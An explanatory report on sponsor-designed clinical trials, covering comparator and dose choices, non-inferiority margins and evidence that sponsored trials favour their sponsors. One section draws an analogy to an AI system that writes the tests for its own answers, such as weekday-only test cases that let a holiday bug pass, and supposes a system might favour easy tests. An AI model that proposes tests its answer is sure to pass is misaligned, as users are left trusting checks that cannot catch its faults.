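# Drug trials designed by their sponsors, and what they teach about AI systems that specify the tests of their own answers

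## What does it mean for a drug maker to design the test of its own drug?

A clinical trial is an experiment on people that compares a treatment with something else, for instance another treatment or a dummy pill. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use trials to decide whether a company may sell a new drug, and the trials that matter most to that decision are called pivotal trials. The company that hopes to sell the drug usually pays for these trials and designs them. It decides what to compare the drug with, what doses to give, which patients to include and what to measure.

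The *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) defines a trial's sponsor as whoever takes responsibility for starting the trial, managing it and arranging its funding. The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. A sponsor need not be a company. In an Australian example from *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, a university was the sponsor, a public research council paid, and both said they had no influence on the design. For a new drug, though, the sponsor is usually the maker, and trials sponsored by the maker favour its product more often than other trials do.

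An AI system is in a similar position when it answers a question and also supplies the way to check its answer. Medicine has decades of experience with drug makers designing trials of their own drugs, so it is a reasonable place to look for what to expect from such systems.

### One trial, from question to verdict

Suppose a company has a new pill for high blood pressure and plans a trial with two arms, or groups of patients who receive different treatments. The company, as the trial's sponsor, starts by writing a protocol, the document that sets out the trial's objectives, design and statistical methods. Someone authorized by the sponsor signs it. The investigators, ICH's term for the doctors who will treat the participants, agree to follow it.

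The company chooses the question its trial will answer. It could ask whether the pill does anything at all, whether it works better than what doctors prescribe now, or whether it works about as well. That choice largely determines the comparator, which is what the new drug is measured against: a placebo (an inert pill that looks the same), another drug, or usual care. A comparison is needed because blood pressure rises and falls by itself, and people often improve because they expect to. As ICH explains in *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), the comparison group shows what would have happened to the patients without the new drug. The company in the example picks a placebo.

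If the sponsor had chosen an established drug as the comparator, it could have tried to show that its own drug was better, or it could have run a non-inferiority trial. A non-inferiority trial succeeds if the new drug is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin that the sponsor sets beforehand. ICH limits this margin to the smallest effect that the established drug reliably has over placebo, because a new drug that fell short by that much might have no effect.

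The company next chooses the dose, one tablet a day, based on results from animals and from small early studies in people. If the comparator were another drug, the company would set that drug's dose too. It also writes the eligibility rules, which admit adults between 40 and 75 with a systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) above 150 and exclude people with kidney disease. A doctor whose patients are mostly around 80 will have to guess how far the result applies to them.

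The endpoint is the outcome by which everyone will judge the trial. Patients take blood pressure pills to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but a trial that counted strokes would need thousands of people and several years. The company chooses the fall in systolic pressure after twelve weeks. That is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about. Here the company has a fairly free hand on paper. ICH wants the protocol to justify the dose and give a reason for the sample size, while for the primary endpoint its list of protocol contents requires only a specific statement of what the endpoint is. (ICH does discuss the fair choice of endpoints in the older guideline on control groups.)

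Sample size follows from arithmetic, though the company supplies the inputs. Say that blood pressure readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the usual unit, and that the company wants a 90 percent chance of detecting a true advantage of 5 mmHg over placebo. With the conventional significance level of 5 percent, the number of people per arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 12² ÷ 5² ≈ 121.

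The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 1.28 from the 90 percent power. The company rounds up to 128 people per arm to leave some slack. Detecting an advantage half as large would require four times as many people.

The company has the least freedom in choosing the significance level, the statistical threshold for success, because regulators expect the conventional figure. With 128 people per arm, the pill must lower blood pressure by about 3 mmHg more than placebo for the trial to succeed. An inert pill would do that by chance in about one trial in forty.

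The sponsor also writes randomisation and blinding into the protocol to protect the comparison it has chosen. Randomisation assigns each participant to an arm by chance, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck, including in ways nobody thought to measure. Blinding means that participants, and usually investigators and the sponsor's staff, do not know who is taking which treatment. Without it, as ICH points out, patients on the real drug might report better results because they expect a benefit, and observers might look harder for improvement in them.

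Other people can object before the trial starts. An ethics committee, whose job is to protect participants' rights, safety and well-being, has to approve the protocol, and in most places the sponsor must also apply to the regulator. ICH also encourages sponsors to consult doctors and patients about the design. During the trial, the sponsor may set up an independent committee to watch the incoming data, but that committee only recommends to the sponsor whether to continue. After the twelve weeks, statisticians compare the two arms by the method in the protocol, which determines whether the trial has succeeded.

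Outsiders' involvement in this work varies. According to *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, some companies only supply the drug for free, while others run the whole trial and publish it without an academic author. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, reproduces a statement from a trial by the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme, which had a role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing.

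The list of authors is a poor guide to the sponsor's role in a trial. Among the 600 trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, industry alone funded 303, and industry analysts worked on the data of 280. At least one author had an industry affiliation in 59 percent of the trials, but the first author had one in only 4.5 percent. Not everyone in the field expects an academic first author to be in charge. The people surveyed in *Stakeholder views about the responsibilities of principal investigators* saw academic leadership as less central to industry-funded trials than to publicly funded ones.

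### Why the maker designs the trial

The law is the main reason. Until 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on drug prices and the weak science behind many drugs' claims, and the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, made it possible for Congress to act. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the government to refuse any new drug for which there was "a lack of substantial evidence" of effectiveness. In the FDA's history of the period, Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, calls this "a revolutionary requirement."

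Congress defined substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. The definition requires the investigators to be experts, but not to be independent of the manufacturer. Congress did not order manufacturers to design the trials, but a company that must produce the evidence or lose the product will want to decide how to produce it.

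Cost also helps explain why drug makers test their own drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial, and an estimate that research and development can cost $2.6 billion per approved drug. Industry funds roughly 70 percent of trials. Others could pay, but few have a reason to take the risk comparable to that of the company, which stands to earn the revenue if the drug succeeds.

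There is also a good scientific reason to let the maker design the trial, because the maker knows the drug best. It has seen the animal studies and the first human results, and it compiles them into the brochure from which investigators learn about the drug. An outsider who set the dose without that information could easily ruin the trial or hurt someone. But whoever knows enough to choose a dose and patients that test the drug fairly can often tell which choices would favour it. This matters even if the company is honest, since its staff may sincerely regard the favourable design as the sensible one.

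### What the regulator sees, and when

A regulator reviews a trial at least twice, the first time before it begins. The 1962 law allowed the government to require reports of laboratory and animal tests before anyone gave a new drug to people. Under ICH's rules, the sponsor submits whatever application local law requires, with enough information to identify the protocol. The regulator can then object to the design before it is too late to change it. It can also recommend designs in advance. For antidepressants, Oostrom notes, the FDA recommends trials against placebo and trials against the current standard treatment.

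The second time is after the results are in, when the company applies for approval and hands over its trial reports. The 1962 law gave the government 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the FDA regulation that explains the statute's phrase, calls for enough detail on a study's design, conduct and analysis for a critical reader to evaluate it. If the protocol did not describe the methods of analysis, the report should explain how the company selected them.

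The regulator sees a good deal, but it evaluates only the design the company brought. ICH's list of protocol contents has no entry for the comparators, doses or endpoints that the company considered and dropped, and a regulator who reads an excellent report of a trial may have no way to know that the company had considered a harder one.

### Well conducted is different from informative

A trial can be good in two separate ways. It can be well conducted, with sound randomisation, effective blinding and few dropouts. Reviewers who summarise medical evidence rate these things as "risk of bias", but the rating does not cover whether the trial's question was fair. A trial can also be informative, which means that a false claim would probably have failed it.

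Regulators distinguish a trial's design from its conduct. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a draft guidance, covers them under separate headings. ICH uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or useless one. Lack of assay sensitivity is most serious in non-inferiority trials, which try to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. If the two drugs produce similar results, the FDA warns, either both worked or neither did. ICH lists depression, anxiety, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions in which effective drugs often fail to beat placebo, even in well-run trials. When participants forget their tablets, the difference between the arms shrinks, which makes it harder for a company to show that its drug is better but easier to show that it is no worse.

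The false-pass rate of a test is the probability that a false claim passes it. If the blood pressure pill is inert, the claim that it works still has a one in forty chance of passing the placebo trial above, so the trial's false-pass rate for that claim is 2.5 percent.

Now suppose the company runs a non-inferiority trial against an established drug, again with 128 people per arm. In past trials that drug lowered pressure by at least 8 mmHg more than placebo, so the company sets the margin at 8 mmHg. If the established drug again beats placebo by exactly 8 mmHg, the inert pill is truly 8 mmHg worse, and again 2.5 percent of such trials pass. If the company instead enrols patients in whom the established drug beats placebo by only 4 mmHg, the inert pill is only 4 mmHg worse, and about 76 percent of trials pass. The randomisation, blinding and follow-up could be flawless in both cases, and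 a reviewer rating risk of bias on those features would give both the same rating.

The rate depends on the claim as well as the test. Suppose the pill does work and lowers pressure by 5 mmHg more than placebo, while the established drug lowers it by 8 more. The placebo trial will succeed more than 90 percent of the time, as it should if the claim is that the pill works. But if doctors take success to mean that the pill is better than what they already prescribe, they are using the trial to test a false claim, and that claim will pass more than 90 percent of the time. Nothing in the trial systematically pushes the estimate of the effect away from its true value, so the trial is not biased in ICH's sense. But the estimate only compares the pill with placebo, which is of little help to a doctor who already prescribes the established drug.

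(The false-pass rate is also distinct from the share of successful drugs that do not work. That share depends on how many useless drugs enter trials in the first place.)

### An AI system that proposes the test of its own answer

A programmer asks an AI system for a function that calculates delivery dates. The system returns the function with ten test cases, and the programmer runs them and finds that all ten pass. In another case, a chemist asks which of two solvents will give a purer product, and the system names one and suggests a measurement to confirm it. In both cases the AI system is the answerer, and the test is a self-specified test, meaning that the answerer chose its design, even if people carry it out. However carefully the programmer runs the ten cases, if they all fall on ordinary weekdays, a function that mishandles public holidays will pass every time, so the false-pass rate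 for that fault is 100 percent.

This report compares the drug maker with the AI system itself, rather than with the company that sells it. Both the drug maker and the system make a claim and also decide what would count against it. An AI company that picks the benchmarks for its own product is also much like a drug maker, since it has revenue at stake, but that is a separate subject. The system that answers the chemist earns nothing from a sale, so we can't assume it has a motive like the drug maker's. If it tends to propose easy tests, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how its developers trained it.

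## How much more often do sponsored trials favour the sponsor?

Around the turn of the century, several companies were selling newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, and some of their trials were head-to-head, comparing two active drugs directly. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviews 42 reports of such trials from journals and conferences. Drug companies had fully or partly funded 33 of them.

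To find out which drug each trial favoured, the researchers took the abstracts (the summaries at the start of the reports) of 30 sponsored trials, replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then scored each abstract from 1 to 6. They agreed every time on which drug an abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 (90 percent) it was the sponsor's. Of the 21 abstracts that had been peer reviewed, 19 favoured the sponsor's drug.

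Some of these wins were narrow. Heres and colleagues used a scale with no midpoint, so if an abstract described the two drugs as about equal, the physicians still had to rate it as favouring one of them, based on minor advantages.

Two trials comparing the same drugs could also reach opposite results, depending on which company had paid for each. To the authors, it appeared that "whichever company sponsors the trial produces the better antipsychotic drug." Two drugs can't each be better than the other in the same patients, at the same doses and by the same measure, so either some of the results were wrong or the trials were testing different things under the same description.

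Heres and a colleague then read the full reports and looked for features that could have helped the sponsor. Many concerned the dose. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that the best dose of risperidone was 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects, such as tremor and stiffness, without extra benefit. Trials by risperidone's maker used 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was its most effective dose. Some drugs also have to be increased slowly to the full dose, which puts them at a disadvantage in a short trial.

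The choice of patients and statistics could also favour the sponsor. Risperidone had been on sale for years before its newer rivals, so a trial might enrol people whom risperidone had already failed to help, and reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded them. Two non-inferiority trials counted the new drug as equivalent if it kept just over 60 percent of the comparator's effect. Some reports gave the sponsor's good results in detail and put the bad ones in a brief sentence at the end, or left them out. Companies presented some trials on several conference posters with different first authors, which made one trial look like several.

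Heres and colleagues call this analysis speculative, since only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show whether the feature had mattered. Their two readers also knew who had sponsored each trial. They considered most of the features subtle and saw no attempt to mislead. Among other remedies, they proposed asking the competitor to suggest the dose range for its own drug.

The physicians did not rate the nine trials without company funding, so we cannot compare the 90 percent figure with one for independent trials. That comparison has to come from the broader literature.

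### The average across medicine

The main summary of that literature is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four co-authors. Cochrane is an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combines 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

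Cochrane expresses the difference as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with favourable results divided by the share of other studies with favourable results. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. For results on whether the product works, the ratio was 1.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.17 to 1.37. So if 60 of every 100 other studies favour the product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies will, with an interval from 70 to 82.

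This figure looks modest next to the 90 percent for antipsychotics, partly because the two measure different things. When a trial compares two companies' drugs, each company should win about half the time if sponsorship doesn't matter and neither company's drugs are better overall. Across trials in general, independent ones often favour the newer treatment anyway, so sponsors have less room to do better.

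The ratio for favourable conclusions, meaning what the authors wrote about their results, was somewhat higher at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Conclusions also agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). Some of the sponsor's advantage therefore seems to come from how authors describe their results, though only six papers address this.

The evidence on harms is too thin to support Cochrane's description of sponsored and other studies as similar. The ratio was 1.37, higher than the one for efficacy, but the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. Only four papers covered harms, and the reviewers graded this evidence as very low in quality, compared with moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

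The estimate has been fairly stable. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the 2012 version of the review found a ratio of 1.32 from 48 papers. It also shows that the pattern varies, with five of 11 studies in various branches of surgery finding an association between sponsorship and positive results.

The Cochrane review concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than its data support. Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random. Companies and public funders may test different drugs for different diseases, and some of those drugs may simply work better. *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, by Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues, warns that studies of commercial funding are often at risk of such confounding, and of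 reporting bias of their own. Lundh is also the lead author of the Cochrane review. Comparing trials of the same drugs, as Oostrom does, is one way to avoid this confounding, but the average in the Cochrane review lacks that protection.

### Sponsored trials are at least as well run

If the sponsors' advantage came from sloppy trials, reviewers could detect it with their usual risk-of-bias ratings. Cochrane's standard form covers randomisation, blinding, dropouts, whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, and whether the report left out outcomes.

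Cochrane found that sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely as the rest to have a low risk of bias from blinding (1.05 to 1.50, based on 13 papers). It found no difference on the other risk-of-bias items. Heres and colleagues also thought the sponsored antipsychotic trials often had better methods than the independent ones. They noted that the independent trials had between 9 and 113 patients per group, which is often too few to detect a difference.

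Screening trials with a quality checklist can increase the sponsored share of the evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with 100 sponsored and 100 independent trials, and 60 of the independent ones have good blinding. At Cochrane's ratio, 75 of the sponsored ones do. If the reviewer keeps only the trials with good blinding, the sponsored share rises from 50 to 56 percent. This filter is sensible because poor blinding distorts results, but it doesn't address a weak comparator or a badly chosen dose. It also leaves the reviewer relying more on trials where the sponsor chose both.

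Cochrane infers "an industry bias that cannot be explained by standard 'Risk of bias' assessments." The claim that these assessments cannot explain the gap between sponsored and other trials is well supported. Calling the gap an industry bias needs more care, because a gap that remains among well-run trials could be due to unfair questions, unpublished failures, or companies picking better drugs to test.

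### Head-to-head trials, and who pays for them

In *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (2015), Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues took a random half of the trial reports that the medical database PubMed listed for 2011 and kept the 319 head-to-head comparisons with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of these trials, and those 182 had enrolled 82 percent of all the participants.

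Of the 319 trials, 249 compared products of different companies, but rival companies rarely sponsored a trial together. Only 23 of the 182 company-funded trials had more than one company sponsor, and in most of those the companies shared ownership of a product or one of them owned both drugs. Just three trials had the support of two companies that each owned one of the competing drugs.

Flacco and colleagues called a trial favourable if the new treatment succeeded on at least one main outcome. In a superiority trial, the new treatment had to do better than the comparison treatment. In a non-inferiority trial, it could do worse, but by no more than a set margin. In an equivalence trial, the two treatments' results could differ by no more than a set amount in either direction. By this standard, 82.3 percent of the company-funded trials were favourable, compared with 62.8 percent of the rest,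 which included trials that named no funder.

They report the difference as an odds ratio of 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7), which can look much larger than Cochrane's 1.27. Odds are the number of successes per failure. The company-funded trials had about 4.6 favourable results for every unfavourable one and the others had about 1.7, and the ratio of those odds is roughly 2.8. Dividing the percentages of favourable results instead, as for a risk ratio, gives 1.31, so the two papers describe a gap of about the same size.

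Company-funded trials were also larger and more often registered, but size did not predict a favourable result after adjustment for funding and design. Design did predict one, with an odds ratio of 3.2 for non-inferiority and equivalence trials compared with superiority trials. Of the company-funded non-inferiority and equivalence trials, 55 of 57 were favourable.

Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) responded to that last figure, 96.5 percent, in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, using their own collection of 175 non-inferiority comparisons from trials published between 1993 and 2009. The new treatment succeeded in 145 of these comparisons (83 percent), and the type of funder made no important difference. They accept that a gap between funders might have opened after 2009, but they saw no clear trend in that direction in their own data. They consider the design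 "safe" for whoever uses it, though how safe depends on the margin.

The two data sets differ on the funder's role. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, 20 of the 28 non-inferiority and equivalence trials without company funding succeeded (71 percent), compared with 55 of the 57 with it (96.5 percent). That gap is unlikely to be chance, even with so few trials. But the sample covers one year's publications, while the reply draws on 17 years and more than twice as many non-inferiority comparisons. The 55 of 57 figure is also a poor measure of sponsorship's effect, because the trial design accounts for most of that success rate.

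Sponsors' greater use of non-inferiority and equivalence designs explains very little of their advantage. They used these designs in 31 percent of their trials, compared with 20 percent of the others. Such trials succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than superiority trials, so using them in an extra 11 percent of trials adds only about 2 points to a gap of nearly 20. The odds ratio for company funding was 2.8 both before and after Flacco and colleagues adjusted for design. Their figures imply that about three quarters of sponsored superiority trials were favourable, compared with about 60 percent of other superiority trials.

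The authors list four explanations but say it is currently impossible to tell how much each contributes. Sponsored trials may be more rigorous, or companies may pay only for trials they expect to win, choose comparators and outcomes that favour them, or leave failures unpublished.

### More recent trials

Guidance still relies on Cochrane's 2017 estimate. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites Cochrane's ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions and adds that trials without industry funding are also open to bias. Several newer samples of individual trials suggest that sponsored trials still favour the sponsor more often.

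*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 percent), and in 80 percent of those funded jointly by industry and others. The comparison includes no trials without industry funding, and heavily cited trials are hardly typical, since doctors may well cite successes more than failures.

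*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) does include trials without industry funding. Biologic therapies are drugs made from living organisms or their products, such as antibodies. The primary outcome was positive in 85 percent of the industry-funded trials and 67 percent of the rest, again a risk ratio of 1.27. Industry-funded trials had positive outcomes more often both among trials with an active comparator and among those with a placebo or no comparator, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 37 trials in the sample lacked industry funding, so splitting them leaves little statistical power to detect a difference.

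*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023) compared the size of the estimated effects in cardiovascular trials, rather than how often the results favoured the sponsor. It found practically no difference between trials with and without industry involvement (a ratio of 1.01). However, industry had funded 88 percent of the trials, and the authors say that they may have missed an association because the comparison group was so small.

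The evidence that sponsored trials favour the sponsor more often is much better than the evidence that they report larger effects. Cochrane had 19 papers on effect size but could not combine them, because they reported their data in different ways and their results varied.

### Should reviewers mark a trial down for its funding?

If the usual ratings miss whatever gives sponsors their advantage, one simple fix would be for reviewers to rate the funding source too. Cochrane's methodologists debated this in 2013. Lisa Bero, who later co-authored the 2017 review, was in favour. She argued that funding fits the definition of a bias because it shifts results systematically in one direction, and that the existing items do not capture the shift. She thought her opponents were assuming that reviewers could identify every way a funder influences a trial and measure it perfectly. She also pointed out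 that when companies have funded every study in a review, bias may be present with no independent study to reveal it.

In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, Sterne (2013) agreed that conflicts of interest were a huge problem and that reviewers were handling it badly. But he saw little evidence that industry trials had worse methods or more fraud. He argued that the problem came mainly from outcomes and whole trials that companies did not report, and from the choice of comparator. A rating of a single published trial is the wrong place to deal with missing trials. If a company publishes its successful trials of a flu drug and withholds the failures, each published result may be sound, but a reviewer who averages them will get a biased estimate.

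One of Sterne's examples is VIGOR, a trial that the drug company Merck sponsored to compare its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach problems but about five times as many heart attacks. The published report suggested that naproxen protects the heart, and Merck kept selling rofecoxib until 2004, when another trial led it to withdraw the drug. As Sterne put it, the results had been "staring the scientific community in the face." A reviewer who marked VIGOR down because Merck paid for it would have had a reason to discount its most important finding.

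The disagreement is partly about whether reviewers can recognise an unfair comparator. The funder's name adds little to their judgement of a trial if they can, but it is a useful warning if they often can't. The warning is crude, because it would apply equally to all 182 company-funded trials in Flacco and colleagues' sample, including any in which the sponsor had chosen the hardest available comparator. A company would gain nothing in the ratings by designing a fairer trial.

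For that reason, Sterne's position seems better for rating individual trials, provided that reviewers do the extra work it calls for. Sterne wanted them to report conflicts of interest routinely, search harder for unpublished results when most of the evidence comes from one company, and examine the comparator closely. He also recommended network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many treatments to rank them all, so that one sponsor's choice of comparator matters less. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also asks authors to describe exactly what the funder did in a trial, partly because readers need this to judge whether the comparator and eligibility criteria were relevant.

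## How can the choice of comparator and dose decide the result?

A reviewer who examines a trial's comparator closely, as Sterne advised, may find that the sponsor chose a weak one, or a good one at the wrong dose. The protocol may also set different rules for handling side effects in the two arms. In a non-inferiority trial, the margin may be so wide that a worse drug passes.

### A comparator that the body barely absorbs

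Chemotherapy often leaves cancer patients short of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. During this shortage, called neutropenia, a fungal infection can be fatal. Amphotericin B is highly effective against fungi, and doctors usually give it intravenously because the gut absorbs it poorly. Pfizer developed a newer antifungal, fluconazole, and several trials compared it with amphotericin B in these patients.

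In *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents*, Johansen and Gotzsche (1999) report that the trials they tried to combine used amphotericin B by mouth for 79 percent of the patients, although this was not an established treatment. Trials that compared amphotericin B with placebo had used the intravenous form for 86 percent of their patients.

Three large trials, with 43 percent of all the patients, also had a third arm that received nystatin, a related drug that doesn't work in these circumstances. Their reports gave one combined result for amphotericin B and nystatin. If 10 percent of patients on amphotericin B and 20 percent of those on nystatin developed an infection, and the two arms were the same size, the combined rate would be 15 percent. A new drug with a rate of 13 percent would then beat the combined group even though it was worse than amphotericin B.

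Separate figures for the two drugs would have solved the problem, but neither Pfizer nor the trials' authors supplied them despite repeated requests, according to *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006). In their first report on the trials, *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting*, Johansen and Gøtzsche suspected "undue industry influence" because seven of nine articles thanked Pfizer for its support. Those acknowledgements are weak evidence about who chose to give amphotericin B orally, but the choice affects the comparison in the same way whoever made it. Fluconazole and amphotericin B had similar effects across 13 trials, but since most of the amphotericin B was oral, a doctor can't conclude that fluconazole is as good as intravenous amphotericin B.

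### How often do cancer drugs face a weak comparator?

Researchers have counted weak comparators most carefully in cancer trials. In *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad (2019) reviewed the FDA's cancer drug approvals from January 2013 to July 2018. Of the 96 approvals based on randomised trials, they judged that 16 (17 percent) relied on a suboptimal comparator. According to The ASCO Post's *Control Arm Quality in Randomized Oncology Trials Leading to FDA Approval*, the most common reasons were that the comparator was known to be inferior to other available drugs or that the protocol did not let doctors combine drugs in the control arm.

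Newer counts of other sets of trials are somewhat lower. *Qualitative assessment of the control arm in oncology randomized clinical trials* (Olivier, 2024) cites a review of 387 trials published between 2017 and 2021, in which 43 comparators (11 percent) were judged suboptimal, with a higher rate in industry-sponsored trials. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked 453 trials of cancer drugs in China against the treatment guidelines in force when each trial received ethical approval. It found 60 suboptimal comparators (13 percent), in trials with 18,610 participants. In one of these trials, the control group of patients with HER2-positive breast cancer received chemotherapy plus a placebo, although the guideline preferred a drug that targets HER2, a protein carried by their tumours.

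These counts may miss some weak comparators, because a protocol can make a comparator sound better than it is. Many cancer trials compare the new drug with "physician's choice", which suggests that patients in that arm get whatever their doctor thinks best. Olivier and two colleagues examined 92 such trials and found that 85 percent restricted the choice to a list. For example, ASCENT tested the drug sacituzumab govitecan in an aggressive form of breast cancer that had spread. Doctors could not choose platinum drugs or anthracyclines for the comparator arm, though 31 percent of its patients had never received a platinum drug and 17 percent had never received an anthracycline. A restricted list can still be fair if it includes the best options, so readers have to check each trial.

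It is harder to show that weak comparators change the results. Among the trials with published results in Zhang and colleagues' sample, all 12 with a suboptimal comparator succeeded, compared with 78 of the 93 others (84 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. If the true success rate had been 84 percent for both groups, all 12 would still have succeeded about one time in eight. A trial in which a new drug beats a weak comparator doesn't test whether the drug is also better than the best existing treatment, though it may be.

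### Haloperidol at the wrong dose

Even a good drug is a poor comparator at the wrong dose. If the dose is too low, the comparator looks less effective than it is, as may have happened in the trials reviewed by Heres and colleagues that capped the olanzapine dose. If the dose is too high, the comparator causes more side effects, and the new drug looks easier to tolerate.

Haloperidol has been one of the most widely prescribed drugs for schizophrenia since the 1970s, and makers of newer antipsychotics often used it as a comparator. Its main drawback is that it causes movement disorders, such as tremor and stiffness, which get worse as the dose rises. These side effects can also make the drug look less effective. A patient who is stiff and slow can resemble one with the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as flat emotions and withdrawal, so their schizophrenia may be rated as more severe.

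The best-known analysis of this problem, *Atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia* (Geddes, Freemantle and colleagues, 2000), combined 52 trials with a total of 12,649 patients. Most of the trials compared newer antipsychotics with haloperidol or another older drug. Their results varied widely, even among trials of the same two drugs. The researchers used meta-regression, which tests whether a feature of the trials predicts their results, and found that the dose of the older drug did. In trials that used 12 mg of haloperidol a day or less, or the equivalent, the newer drugs had no advantage in reducing symptoms or in overall tolerability (measured by how many patients dropped out), though they still caused fewer movement disorders. Geddes and colleagues concluded that doctors should usually start treatment with an older drug.

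Hugenholtz, Heerdink and colleagues (2006) measured how far the doses exceeded official advice in *Haloperidol Dose When Used as Active Comparator in Randomized Controlled Trials*. The American label for haloperidol recommends 1 to 6 mg a day for moderate symptoms and 6 to 15 mg for severe ones. Of the 49 trials that reported the average dose patients took, 46 had an average above 6 mg and 17 had one above 15 mg. The highest average was 28 mg. A change in official advice can't explain these doses, because the researchers found no change in the recommendations after the newer drugs arrived.

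A more innocent explanation is that the trials followed medical practice. Some audits have found that doctors gave more haloperidol than official advice allowed, and severely ill patients may need higher doses. Hugenholtz and colleagues answer that trials seldom enrolled the most severely ill, because the entry rules were strict and participants had to be able to give informed consent. The average dose also fell, from 18.8 mg a day in trials published between 1988 and 1994 to 11.5 mg in those from 2000 to 2004. But the study did not compare company-funded trials with others, so it doesn't show whether sponsors used higher doses than independent researchers did.

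Leucht and colleagues made the main challenge to Geddes and colleagues in 2009, in *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia*. They analysed 150 double-blind trials with 21,533 participants, and excluded other trials because those systematically favoured the newer drugs. Four of the nine newer drugs reduced symptoms more than older ones did, by a small to medium amount. The comparison of symptoms did not clearly differ between trials that used more than 12 mg of haloperidol and trials that used less. Higher doses of haloperidol usually caused more movement disorders, but even low doses caused more than the newer drugs did. The researchers also tried a cutoff of 7.5 mg, but only 12 trials had used doses that low, so they had little data on low doses.

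More recently, Lin, Siafis and colleagues (2026), in *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, pooled 15 trials that assigned patients to fixed doses of haloperidol, from 4 to 20 mg a day. The drug's effect on hallucinations and delusions levelled off at about 10 mg. Its effect on negative symptoms peaked at about the same dose and weakened above it. If that is right, an average of 10 or 12 mg was above the label's range for moderate illness but not much above the most effective dose. Comparators at 20 mg are harder to defend, because they would make haloperidol look worse on negative symptoms, where makers of the newer drugs claimed an important advantage.

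There is good evidence that high doses of the older drugs exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage in causing fewer movement disorders. Whether they also exaggerated the newer drugs' effect on the illness is still disputed. Geddes and colleagues' analysis suggests that they did, but a larger one by Leucht and colleagues suggests that they did not.

### Different rules for the two arms

A protocol can start both drugs at sensible doses and still put one at a disadvantage later through its rules for handling side effects. These rules specify whether doctors should reduce the dose, pause the treatment or give supportive care, which means other drugs that make the treatment easier to tolerate.

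Jørgensen and colleagues describe a trial that compared voriconazole, Pfizer's successor to fluconazole, with intravenous amphotericin B for invasive infections with the mould Aspergillus. Amphotericin B can cause reactions during the infusion and damage the kidneys, so doctors are advised to give other medicines beforehand and to replace fluids and salts. The protocol required neither, although treatment was meant to last 84 days. Patients given voriconazole stayed on it for an average of 77 days, compared with only 10 for those given amphotericin B. Jørgensen and colleagues found no criticism of the trial's design in 18 articles that cited its main conclusions.

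Many cancer drugs cause neutropenia, a shortage of neutrophils, so cancer trials often have rules about it. Doctors can lower the dose, or they can give G-CSF, a growth factor that prompts the bone marrow to make more neutrophils and so helps a patient stay on the full dose. The ASCENT protocol called for a lower dose of the comparator after a first severe episode of neutropenia with fever, but it did not advise a lower dose of the new drug after the same episode. Patients on the new drug could therefore continue at full strength for longer.

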